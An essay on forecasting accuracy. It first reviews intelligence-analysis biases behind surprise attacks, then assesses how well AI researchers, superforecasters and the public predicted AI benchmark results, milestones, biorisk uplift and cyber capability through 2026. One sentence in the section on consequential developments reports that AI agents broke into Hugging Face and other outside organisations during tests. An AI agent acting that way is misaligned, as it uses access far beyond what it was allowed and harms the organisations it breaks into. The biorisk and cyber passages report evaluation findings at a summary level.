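*Cognitive traps for intelligence analysis* calls mirror-imaging, the assumption that other people think as the analyst does, the most common personality trap. In the closest classic experiment, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students in 1977 to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated that 62% of other students would also agree, while those who refused estimated 33%.

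The psychologist Robyn Dawes later argued that this can be sensible, because a person's own choice is evidence about other people's. Someone who starts out thinking every possible share of willing students is equally likely, and then observes one willing student, should estimate the share at two-thirds, even if the student they observe is themselves. Both groups' answers were close to what this rule gives.

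It is reasonable to assume that a stranger is like oneself only until better evidence is available. Foreign governments provide plenty of evidence, though it can be hard to interpret. In a later essay that SKMurphy also excerpts, Wohlstetter pointed out that how readily an adversary takes risks depends on what he thinks the risks are, which depends on his view of us. She thought the Americans had underestimated the risks that Japan would take in 1941 and Khrushchev in 1962, and that Japan and Khrushchev had underestimated how strongly the Americans would respond.

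In *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”*, Bar (2025), a former Israeli intelligence officer, sees another version of the error in how analysts treat mass movements. They imagine a movement as one person weighing costs and benefits, but movements usually don't work that way.

### Conceptions that survive the evidence

Ephraim Kam, another former Israeli analyst, examined eleven surprise attacks between 1940 and 1973 in *Surprise Attack* (1988). He found that analysts often held on to their conceptions of the enemy despite contrary information, and considered this one of the main causes of surprise. Douglas MacEachin, who had run the CIA's analysis, wrote in his foreword to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that analysts too often interpret new information through their existing model, when they should use it to reassess the model's premises.

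Experiments with urns show how people can undervalue evidence. An urn is equally likely to contain two-thirds red balls and one-third white, or the reverse. Each red ball drawn doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red, and each white ball halves them. After 12 red balls and 8 white, the odds are 2⁴, or 16 to 1. People typically give much lower odds, a pattern that psychologists call conservatism.

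This matters most when the evidence consists of many weak clues. Suppose the odds against an attack are 1,000 to 1, and ten independent clues arrive, each twice as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it isn't. Together they multiply the odds of an attack by 1,024, making it about as likely as not. An analyst who dismisses each clue because it proves little by itself will still be at 1,000 to 1.

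Beliefs can outlast the evidence that produced them, as Heuer notes in *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*. In a 1975 experiment by Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received made-up scores. After the experimenters explained that the scores were invented, people given high scores still rated their own ability higher than people given low scores did.

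### What organisations add

Governments decide what intelligence to collect before their analysts have anything to interpret. An agency asks its collectors about threats it already knows, and their reports reinforce the belief that those threats are the important ones. Bar compares this to searching under a streetlight. Until 1937, American signals intelligence had only one Japanese linguist. After 1950, the United States built up Russian studies and language training for the contest with the Soviet Union, which Bar thinks drew attention away from other emerging threats.

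Allies can make the problem worse. In 1973, according to Bar, American intelligence accepted the Israeli view that the Egyptians were on an exercise and passed it back to Israel, where it looked like independent confirmation.

Secrecy keeps people from putting clues together, as it did before Pearl Harbor. Schelling compared such intelligence to a string of pearls "too precious to wear". Budgets and alliances also lead officials to focus on familiar enemies. Schelling observed that appropriations hearings, bargaining between the armed services and public debate all seem to need a few vivid, oversimplified dangers. The officials who plan are busy, and they also have to take part in these hearings, negotiations and debates.

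A false alarm can damage the career of the officer who raises it. Schelling mentions the watchman who knows he will be reprimanded for getting his superior out of bed. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) describes in a note how David Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff, took the threat of war seriously in May 1973, when no war came. Elazar later complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers, and in October, when he was right, he failed to persuade his colleagues. Betts also repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who denied every prediction of war from 1903 to 1950 and boasted that he had been wrong only twice.

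Even a correct warning can look like a false alarm if the defenders mobilise and the attacker calls off the attack as a result.

### Can better procedures prevent surprise?

Betts, a political scientist, argued in the same article that no reorganisation can eliminate intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, leaders have little time, and each remedy creates a new problem. Planning for the worst case is expensive and can provoke the adversary. Appointing an official devil's advocate can become a formality. Giving rival experts equal influence strengthens bad arguments along with good ones, and the leader who must choose between them is usually not an expert.

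Two intelligence failures a year apart called for opposite remedies. In October 1973, officials dismissed raw warnings because they contradicted finished analysis. A Senate committee partly blamed the American failure over Cyprus in 1974 on officials who preferred the latest raw reports to finished analysis. After the 1973 war, an Israeli commission proposed reforms such as an intelligence adviser to the prime minister and a central evaluation unit. The United States already had counterparts to both, but American intelligence had also missed the war.

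The threshold for raising an alarm creates a similar difficulty. Kam recommended that agencies require less certainty before they issue a warning. Suppose an attack would do an unprepared country fifty times as much harm as a needless mobilisation, and that mobilising in time would prevent all the harm from the attack. The country should then mobilise whenever the chance of attack exceeds 2%. But if it mobilises when the chance is 2%, 49 in 50 alarms will be false, and people will soon stop listening.

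Barnea thinks pessimists like Betts give up too early. He points out that Israel never made the main reforms its commissions recommended, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. He also lists successful warnings. For example, he writes that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, warned a year ahead that the Shah of Iran would fall, which allowed Israel to stockpile oil. Bar, however, counts Israeli intelligence among the services that the Iranian revolution surprised.

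Barnea was replying to the Israeli military historian Azar Gat, who had found that every attempt at a surprise attack at the start of a war in the twentieth century succeeded. *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (Gat, 2024) lists thirteen such attacks, from Japan's on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. In his rejoinder to Barnea, Gat says that no intelligence reform or method changed the result, but he thinks partial warning can still be valuable. In 1973 Israeli intelligence did not expect war, but its reports of the Syrian build-up led the army to increase its tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177, which Gat believes saved the area.

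Others doubt that analysts are the main problem. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) blames political leaders who did not believe the warnings they received. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) extends this argument to the 7 October attack and argues that leaders' worldviews and political priorities affect whether they challenge, discount or ignore a warning. Better analytic procedures would do little to change how leaders respond.

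### Bias or reasonable inference?

Psychologists have reproduced anchoring many times, including in the 2014 Many Labs project, which tested it with more than 6,000 participants. Tversky and Kahneman also found that experienced research psychologists put too much faith in small samples, so expertise does not remove every bias of this kind. But the anchoring experiments used questions with known answers, and the wheel's number was irrelevant by design. An analyst's previous estimate usually contains real information, so staying close to it is often right.

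Case studies are weaker evidence, because scholars usually choose cases in which the analysts failed. Ben-Zvi (1995), in *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, notes how much of the postwar research concentrated on famous attacks such as Pearl Harbor. As Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, points out, successful warnings may go unnoticed even within the government. A fair test needs all four combinations of forecast and outcome:

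| | Attack came | No attack came |
|---|---|---|
| **Analysts expected no attack** | The famous surprises | Most days, which few people study |
| **Analysts expected an attack** | The American warning before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 | False alarms, and attacks that the enemy called off |

Gat retells a story about two parrots that Zeira, Israel's intelligence chief in 1973, used to defend himself. A red parrot predicts war every day and a blue one predicts peace, and the blue one is right for thousands of days. Zeira asked which one people would believe. Despite its record, the blue parrot is useless as a warning because it predicts peace whatever the enemy does.

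Gat, by contrast, argues from his thirteen cases that if every surprise attack succeeds, differences in bias or personality cannot explain the outcomes. A bias that all analysts share could still explain them, but Gat's own explanation also fits. He argues that defenders can usually see an army gathering but can reasonably take it for a bluff, an exercise or a defensive move.

Every attack on Gat's list achieved surprise, but this may partly reflect selection. An attacker who learns that the defender is ready can wait or give up, and such cases never reach the list. Gat replies that it is still remarkable that every attack that went ahead achieved surprise. That would be much less remarkable if attackers mostly went ahead when they had good reason to think the defender was unprepared.

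It is also too easy to find a bias after a failure. Conservatism means giving too much weight to prior beliefs, but Tversky and Kahneman found that people can also give them too little. They told people that a man came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, or from one of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and added a description that gave no clue to his profession. People gave a 50% chance that he was an engineer in both cases, when they should have said 70% and 30%. An analyst who dismisses a war scare can therefore seem conservative if war comes, and one who believes it can seem to have ignored base rates if it doesn't. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* notes that hindsight bias also leads critics to overestimate how well they would have done.

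Better evidence could separate bias from reasonable inference. Researchers could give similar groups of analysts the same file, changing only the previous estimate attached to it, which they would assign at random. If the groups' forecasts differed, the earlier estimate must have influenced them. Researchers could also track how analysts revise their forecasts over time. If an analyst uses evidence well, the direction of her next revision should be unpredictable, so a regular pattern of small revisions in the same direction would suggest that she is giving new evidence too little weight.

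Researchers can also test for this bias by checking analysts' calibration, as long as they choose the questions before they know the answers. If familiar dangers happen less often than analysts predict and unfamiliar ones more often, the analysts are biased towards the familiar. If both happen about as often as predicted, the famous surprises are misses that even good forecasters should expect. The test requires dated probabilities for many questions, which AI forecasters now record.

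## How well have experts forecast AI benchmark results and milestones?

In 2016, the research group AI Impacts began asking people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences for dated forecasts of AI progress. Many of the dates have passed, so those forecasts can be compared with what happened. Since 2021, several contests and panels have also asked for forecasts of benchmark scores.

### Surveys of AI researchers

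In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a high school history essay and writing a best-selling novel. About a fifth of the people she contacted replied, 352 in all. For each milestone, they estimated how long it would be before AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching it.

The researchers' forecasts were fairly good. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the answers in 2023 and found that six of the median dates were too early and six too late. The researchers had expected AI to play poker at World Series level in 2019 and to write a good history essay in 2023, and he judged both dates exactly right. Only one outcome fell outside the researchers' range. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not. Across all 32 milestones,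 the forecasts had a Brier score of about 0.21 in early 2023, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

Early and late dates were evenly split because errors in different areas cancelled out. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, language and programming advanced faster than the 2016 group expected, while game-playing and robotics advanced more slowly.

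Grace repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, and about 740 researchers answered. This time nine milestones arrived before the median date and none after it. At least three of the nine had already happened before the survey. For example, the program Pluribus had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers' median date for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and, by Alexander's grading, met five more, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

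The count of nine early milestones and none late exaggerates how poor the forecasts were. Every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander graded them in 2023. The dates by which the researchers gave each milestone a 10% chance of arriving are a better test. If the researchers had been well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones would have arrived before those dates, but eight did. A single product reached five of the nine early milestones, so those five are not independent errors. The forecasts were still poor, especially for milestones that AI had already reached before the survey.

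Many of the answers look like round numbers. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away, and in 2022, 16 of them were exactly five years away. The researchers also poorly predicted the order in which milestones would be reached. Alexander put the correlation between the expected and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2. In both surveys, Angry Birds was among the milestones they expected soonest, and AI still had not reached it when he wrote. This may not be a real error, because the survey asked when a task would be feasible, meaning that a well-funded laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, and no major laboratory seems to have tried very hard to win at Angry Birds.

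AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, with 2,778 researchers, and again in December 2024. For the 2024 round, it sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The 2024 results came out only in September 2026. People at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

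The best-known question in these surveys is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. The median year for a 50% chance was 2061 in the first survey, 2059 or 2060 in the second (published figures differ by a year), 2047 in the third and 2042 in the fourth. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but all three revisions moved the date earlier. This is weak evidence that researchers were updating too slowly, because all three would go the same way one time in four if each were equally likely to go either way, and because different people answered each survey.

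Some of the later forecasts can soon be checked. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that the 2023 group gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment-processing website, and to fine-tune a language model, by 2028.

### Mathematics

AI researchers' largest forecasting errors may turn out to be in mathematics. In 2016, their median forecast was that AI would match the top competitors in the Putnam, a hard contest for university students, in 2051, and would prove new theorems good enough for top journals to publish in 2066. By 2022, researchers had moved these dates forward to 2027 and 2037, much larger changes than for almost any other milestone.

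The December 2024 survey asked about a harder achievement, solving a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The researchers' median date for AI to do this was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and only one has an accepted solution so far.

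In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the standard equations for three-dimensional fluid flow always have smooth solutions. If the solution is correct, the median forecast was 28 years too late. But mathematicians have not verified it, and Todd wrote on 24 October that formal validation could take several years. The Clay Institute awards a prize only after a solution has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it.

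The case that researchers underestimated AI in mathematics doesn't depend on this one result. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. If even a few of those solutions hold up and are good enough for a top journal, AI reached the 2016 survey's theorem milestone about 40 years before that survey's median date and about 11 years before the 2022 survey's.

Other forecasters gave widely varying estimates for such problems. In a 2025 survey that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%. Todd, who writes about AI timelines and expected faster progress than most people, had estimated a 7% chance by December 2027. If the Navier–Stokes solution stands, its surprisal under his estimate is 3.8 bits. He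 names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### Steinhardt's contest, 2021

Someone has to judge whether AI has reached a milestone such as "write a good essay". Benchmarks are easier to score. In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt arranged a contest in which superforecasters at Hypermind, a forecasting company, predicted results on two of the hardest benchmarks of the time.

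Forecasters underestimated progress on MATH, a set of problems from high school mathematics contests. The best model scored about 7% when the benchmark came out. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

The other benchmark, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. The best score was 44% at the time of the forecast, and the forecasters expected 57% by June 2022. The actual score was 68%, which they had also considered very unlikely. Planned Obsolescence notes that GPT-4 scored 86.4% soon afterwards, close to the level of an expert in each subject.

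Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did, although he believed he was more optimistic than most of his colleagues. His mid-2022 predictions for the following summer were much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well within the range he expected. Two results can't establish that he was calibrated, but they suggest that he had learned from the first miss.

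Forecasters on Metaculus had a mixed record around the same period. In a tournament with cash prizes, they underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in measures of research output, according to an analysis on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. They also overestimated economic indicators, though by less. The analyst warned that nobody else had checked the results thoroughly.

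Yes-or-no questions about AI may be somewhat harder to forecast than others. Alexander cites Vasco Grilo's comparison of 1,373 resolved Metaculus questions, 56 of them about AI. Grilo measured how much better the site's forecasts scored than a simple formula based on how often an event has happened before. The improvement was about 30% smaller for AI questions (0.88) than for all questions (1.25). Alexander notes that Metaculus may have chosen harder questions about AI.

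### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022

The tournament that produced the 2.3% forecast for an Olympiad gold medal ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half domain experts, answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams. They could revise their answers throughout. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy because they wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

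By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. Four of these were about AI's scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading test with long passages), and the Olympiad medal. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
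| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, the experts' total surprisal would be 9 bits and the superforecasters' would be 15. The true gap is smaller because the outcomes are related.

Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The difference between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The climate questions help explain why the experts' lead on AI did not extend to the full set. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters'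 median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts had again expected faster change than the superforecasters, but this time it made them less accurate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general expectation of rapid technological progress rather than special insight into AI.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the third percentile of participants. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions asked about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, unlike scores on MATH, for which a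 forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the "no change" algorithm, but they did not beat the algorithm that continued the trend.

The organisers had also hoped to learn whose long-term warnings to trust, so they compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were close to zero.

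More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, and at least one AI forecast already looks badly wrong. Both groups expected the most expensive AI training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. A commenter on the Planned Obsolescence post pointed out that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters had raised theirs slightly. The discussion seems to have made the experts' forecast less accurate.

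### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, got a more encouraging result from a survey it ran at the start of 2025. The 421 participants, recruited mostly through its newsletter and social media, were not a cross-section of experts. About three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience with AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 12 years before the median in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024.

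Their forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on several benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems where a score of 1 means matching human experts, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Epoch AI, which analysed the survey, cautions that the RE-Bench result used only five of the seven problems and that newer models might have scored higher.

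The respondents' forecasts were too low by 13 points on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and by 20 points on Cybench. Their forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software, was 7 points too high. Even together, all the models in Epoch AI's own runs had solved only 87% of the problems.

The scores that respondents started from may have affected these comparisons. Shortly before the survey, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model that raised the top FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the top SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to about 72%. The survey's organisers updated some of the reference figures several weeks after releasing it, so some respondents worked from older scores. A forecast of 40% on FrontierMath would be a predicted gain of 38 percentage points for someone starting from 2%, but only 16 for someone starting from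 24%.

The respondents did less well on questions about risk. OpenAI had a system for rating how dangerous its models were in several areas, and the survey asked whether each rating would rise during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability of models to act on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three rose. The average Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Almost two-thirds of that comes from the 30% forecast. (OpenAI removed a fourth area, persuasion, before the question could be settled.)

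Respondents also underestimated AI companies' revenue growth. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was partly out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure, about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, would have given only $19.2 billion.

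By contrast, they overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and the figure was about 0.6%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a larger project in June 2025. Its panel includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, who answer new questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the aim as tracking what these groups believe and why. Because all three groups answer the same questions at the same time, the panel should eventually allow much fairer comparisons than the earlier studies do.

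So far, AI has advanced faster on benchmarks than most panel members expected. Todd, who joined in August 2025, forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected slower progress than Todd did. The best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest respondents had predicted the 2025 figure almost exactly many months earlier, so the panel probably had access to the information it needed for a good forecast.

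The panel also underestimated results on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming problems, but published figures for the actual score differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* compares a forecast of 14% with an actual score of 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 15 hard problems. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. These scores correspond to five and eight correct answers out of 15, so both may come from the same set, with a different model or a later run solving three more problems, but this is a guess. Both scores are far above 14%, though 15 problems give only a rough measure of ability.

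A more recent forecast went out of date while the panel was still answering. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, members predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would have by the end of the year, as measured on software tasks by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The starting value was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

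On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. Todd writes that AI reached three hours in April, presumably counting from the model's release rather than METR's update. AI had therefore reached this level before the survey closed, although the panel had expected it around the end of December. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, which still looked plausible in October.

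Panel members also forecast economic effects, and some were closer. Most expected that workers would use AI to help with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Todd reports that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and they were right. Revenue was again an exception. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

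### Who forecast best?

In his October 2026 comparison, Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress the most. He thinks AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and that company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, "and only a little".

The evidence for the lower part of this ranking is fairly good. The public did much worse than domain experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, and the experts beat the superforecasters on all four AI outcomes. But that last gap may have closed since then. In spring 2026, the superforecasters' median for the 80% time horizon was slightly higher than the experts'. They also expected it to reach eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. If AI keeps advancing quickly, superforecasters will probably be more accurate than experts on these questions.

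Todd's claim about company leaders is harder to accept. He suggests that things they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. The upper end is three times as long as predicted, which is more than a little. But Todd's own FrontierMath forecast was off by a larger factor in the opposite direction. He expected a score of 97% to take more than four years, and AI came within three points of that in about one year.

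Some of the leaders' best-known predictions were wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, had graded five public forecasts by September 2026 and counted four as misses. Three of the four came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But five forecasts are a tiny sample, and the site deliberately chooses the loudest ones. It also grades a prediction as "missed" whether it comes true a few months late or never does.

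Leaders of AI companies see models before outsiders do, but they also benefit when investors and customers expect rapid progress. They seldom attach probabilities to their public statements, so their forecasts can't be properly compared with those of the other groups.

The AI Digest respondents have the best published record of any large group at forecasting benchmark results. They had the advantage of forecasting only one year ahead, whereas participants in the 2022 tournament forecast up to three years ahead. They were also enthusiasts who followed AI closely, but the survey provides some evidence that they did not do well merely because they expected fast progress. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the others but were no more accurate.

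The table brings together the main results. Forecasts are medians unless it gives a probability.

| Study and forecasters | Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016: 352 researchers | 32 milestones | Dates from 2019 to 2066 | By 2023, six dates too early and six too late |
| AI Impacts, 2022: about 740 researchers | The same 32 milestones | Dates from 2024 to 2037 | By 2023, nine milestones reached early |
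| AI Impacts, December 2024: 1,580 researchers | Long-unsolved maths problem | About 2054 | OpenAI claim in September 2026, not verified |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021: superforecasters | MATH, June 2022 | 13% | 50% |
| | MMLU, June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022: 169 people | Four AI outcomes | Average probability 9.7% (superforecasters), 24.6% (experts) | All four occurred |
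| | Price of renewable hydrogen, 2024 | $4.50 per kg (superforecasters), $3.50 (experts) | $7.50 per kg |
| AI Digest, for the end of 2025: 421 people | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| | RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| | OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| | Cybench | 62% | 82% |
| | Rise in OpenAI's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level | 30% probability | Occurred |
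| | Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, from 2025: experts, superforecasters and the public | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| | LiveCodeBench Pro | 14% | 33% or 53% |
| | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours | 3 hours reached by spring 2026 |

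## Did forecasters foresee the most consequential AI developments?

Benchmark scores matter mostly because of what people, or AI systems acting alone, might do with the skills measured. Since the start of 2025, models have matched expert virologists on a difficult test, and their cyber skills have grown faster than the British government's testers had estimated. A Chinese company's models nearly caught up with the best American ones, and AI agents broke into Hugging Face and other outside organisations during tests. Some forecasters had given probabilities or dates for developments like these, while other people had warned of them without giving either.

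### Biology

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how much large language models (LLMs) would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year.

The researchers then described 13 capabilities that LLMs might reach and asked what the risk would be in 2028 if they did. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. If a model did this, the median expert thought the annual risk would be 1.5%, or about one such epidemic every 67 years instead of every 330. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

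In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected that models would not match expert virologists on a virology test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on the text-only questions.

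The two risk estimates also limit the probability that experts could have given to an early pass. The 1.5% figure assumed that a model would pass the test in early 2026. A forecaster who held both median views, a 0.3% risk overall and a 1.5% risk if a model passes, could not consistently have given the pass more than a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. For that forecaster, the surprisal was therefore at least 2.3 bits.

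Some people had expected faster progress. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks. He did not give a probability.

Answering questions about experiments is easier than carrying them out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and LLMs without safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. On the trial's main measure, four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not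 statistically significant.

With only nine successes, the trial couldn't rule out a fairly large effect in either direction (the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates was 0.24 to 2.62). People with LLMs did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of them completed the step. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

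For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out. The table gives the median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
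| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because the virologists had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. But they expected LLMs to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected LLMs to double it, so the virologists may have been closer on the effect of LLMs. The samples were small, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

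Forecasters had underestimated AI on the virology test and overestimated it in the laboratory. The 1.5% risk estimate is also in doubt. When Parry and colleagues ran their first survey, o3 had already matched the virologists, yet the median risk for 2028 was 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after respondents learned the trial's results. Most of these respondents were not among the earlier experts, but their definition of an outbreak was broader, which should have made their estimates higher. Either they didn't know about o3's result or they thought it mattered much less than the earlier experts had supposed.

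The AI Digest respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar risks. Epoch AI thinks they underestimated how much LLMs could help people without expertise. But the rating reflects OpenAI's own judgement, and the company first raised it as a precaution, without definitive evidence that its model could help a novice do serious harm.

There is also evidence of larger effects. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Writing a plan is only part of recreating a virus. However, Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and later models may help more. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected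 7% of LLM users to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

### Cyber capability

UK AISI also estimates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, using an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends.

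Over two years, a horizon that doubles every eight months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 34-fold. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Six months of growth at the faster rate would bring that to about 39 minutes. Yet Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks in the set that would take a human expert eight hours or more.

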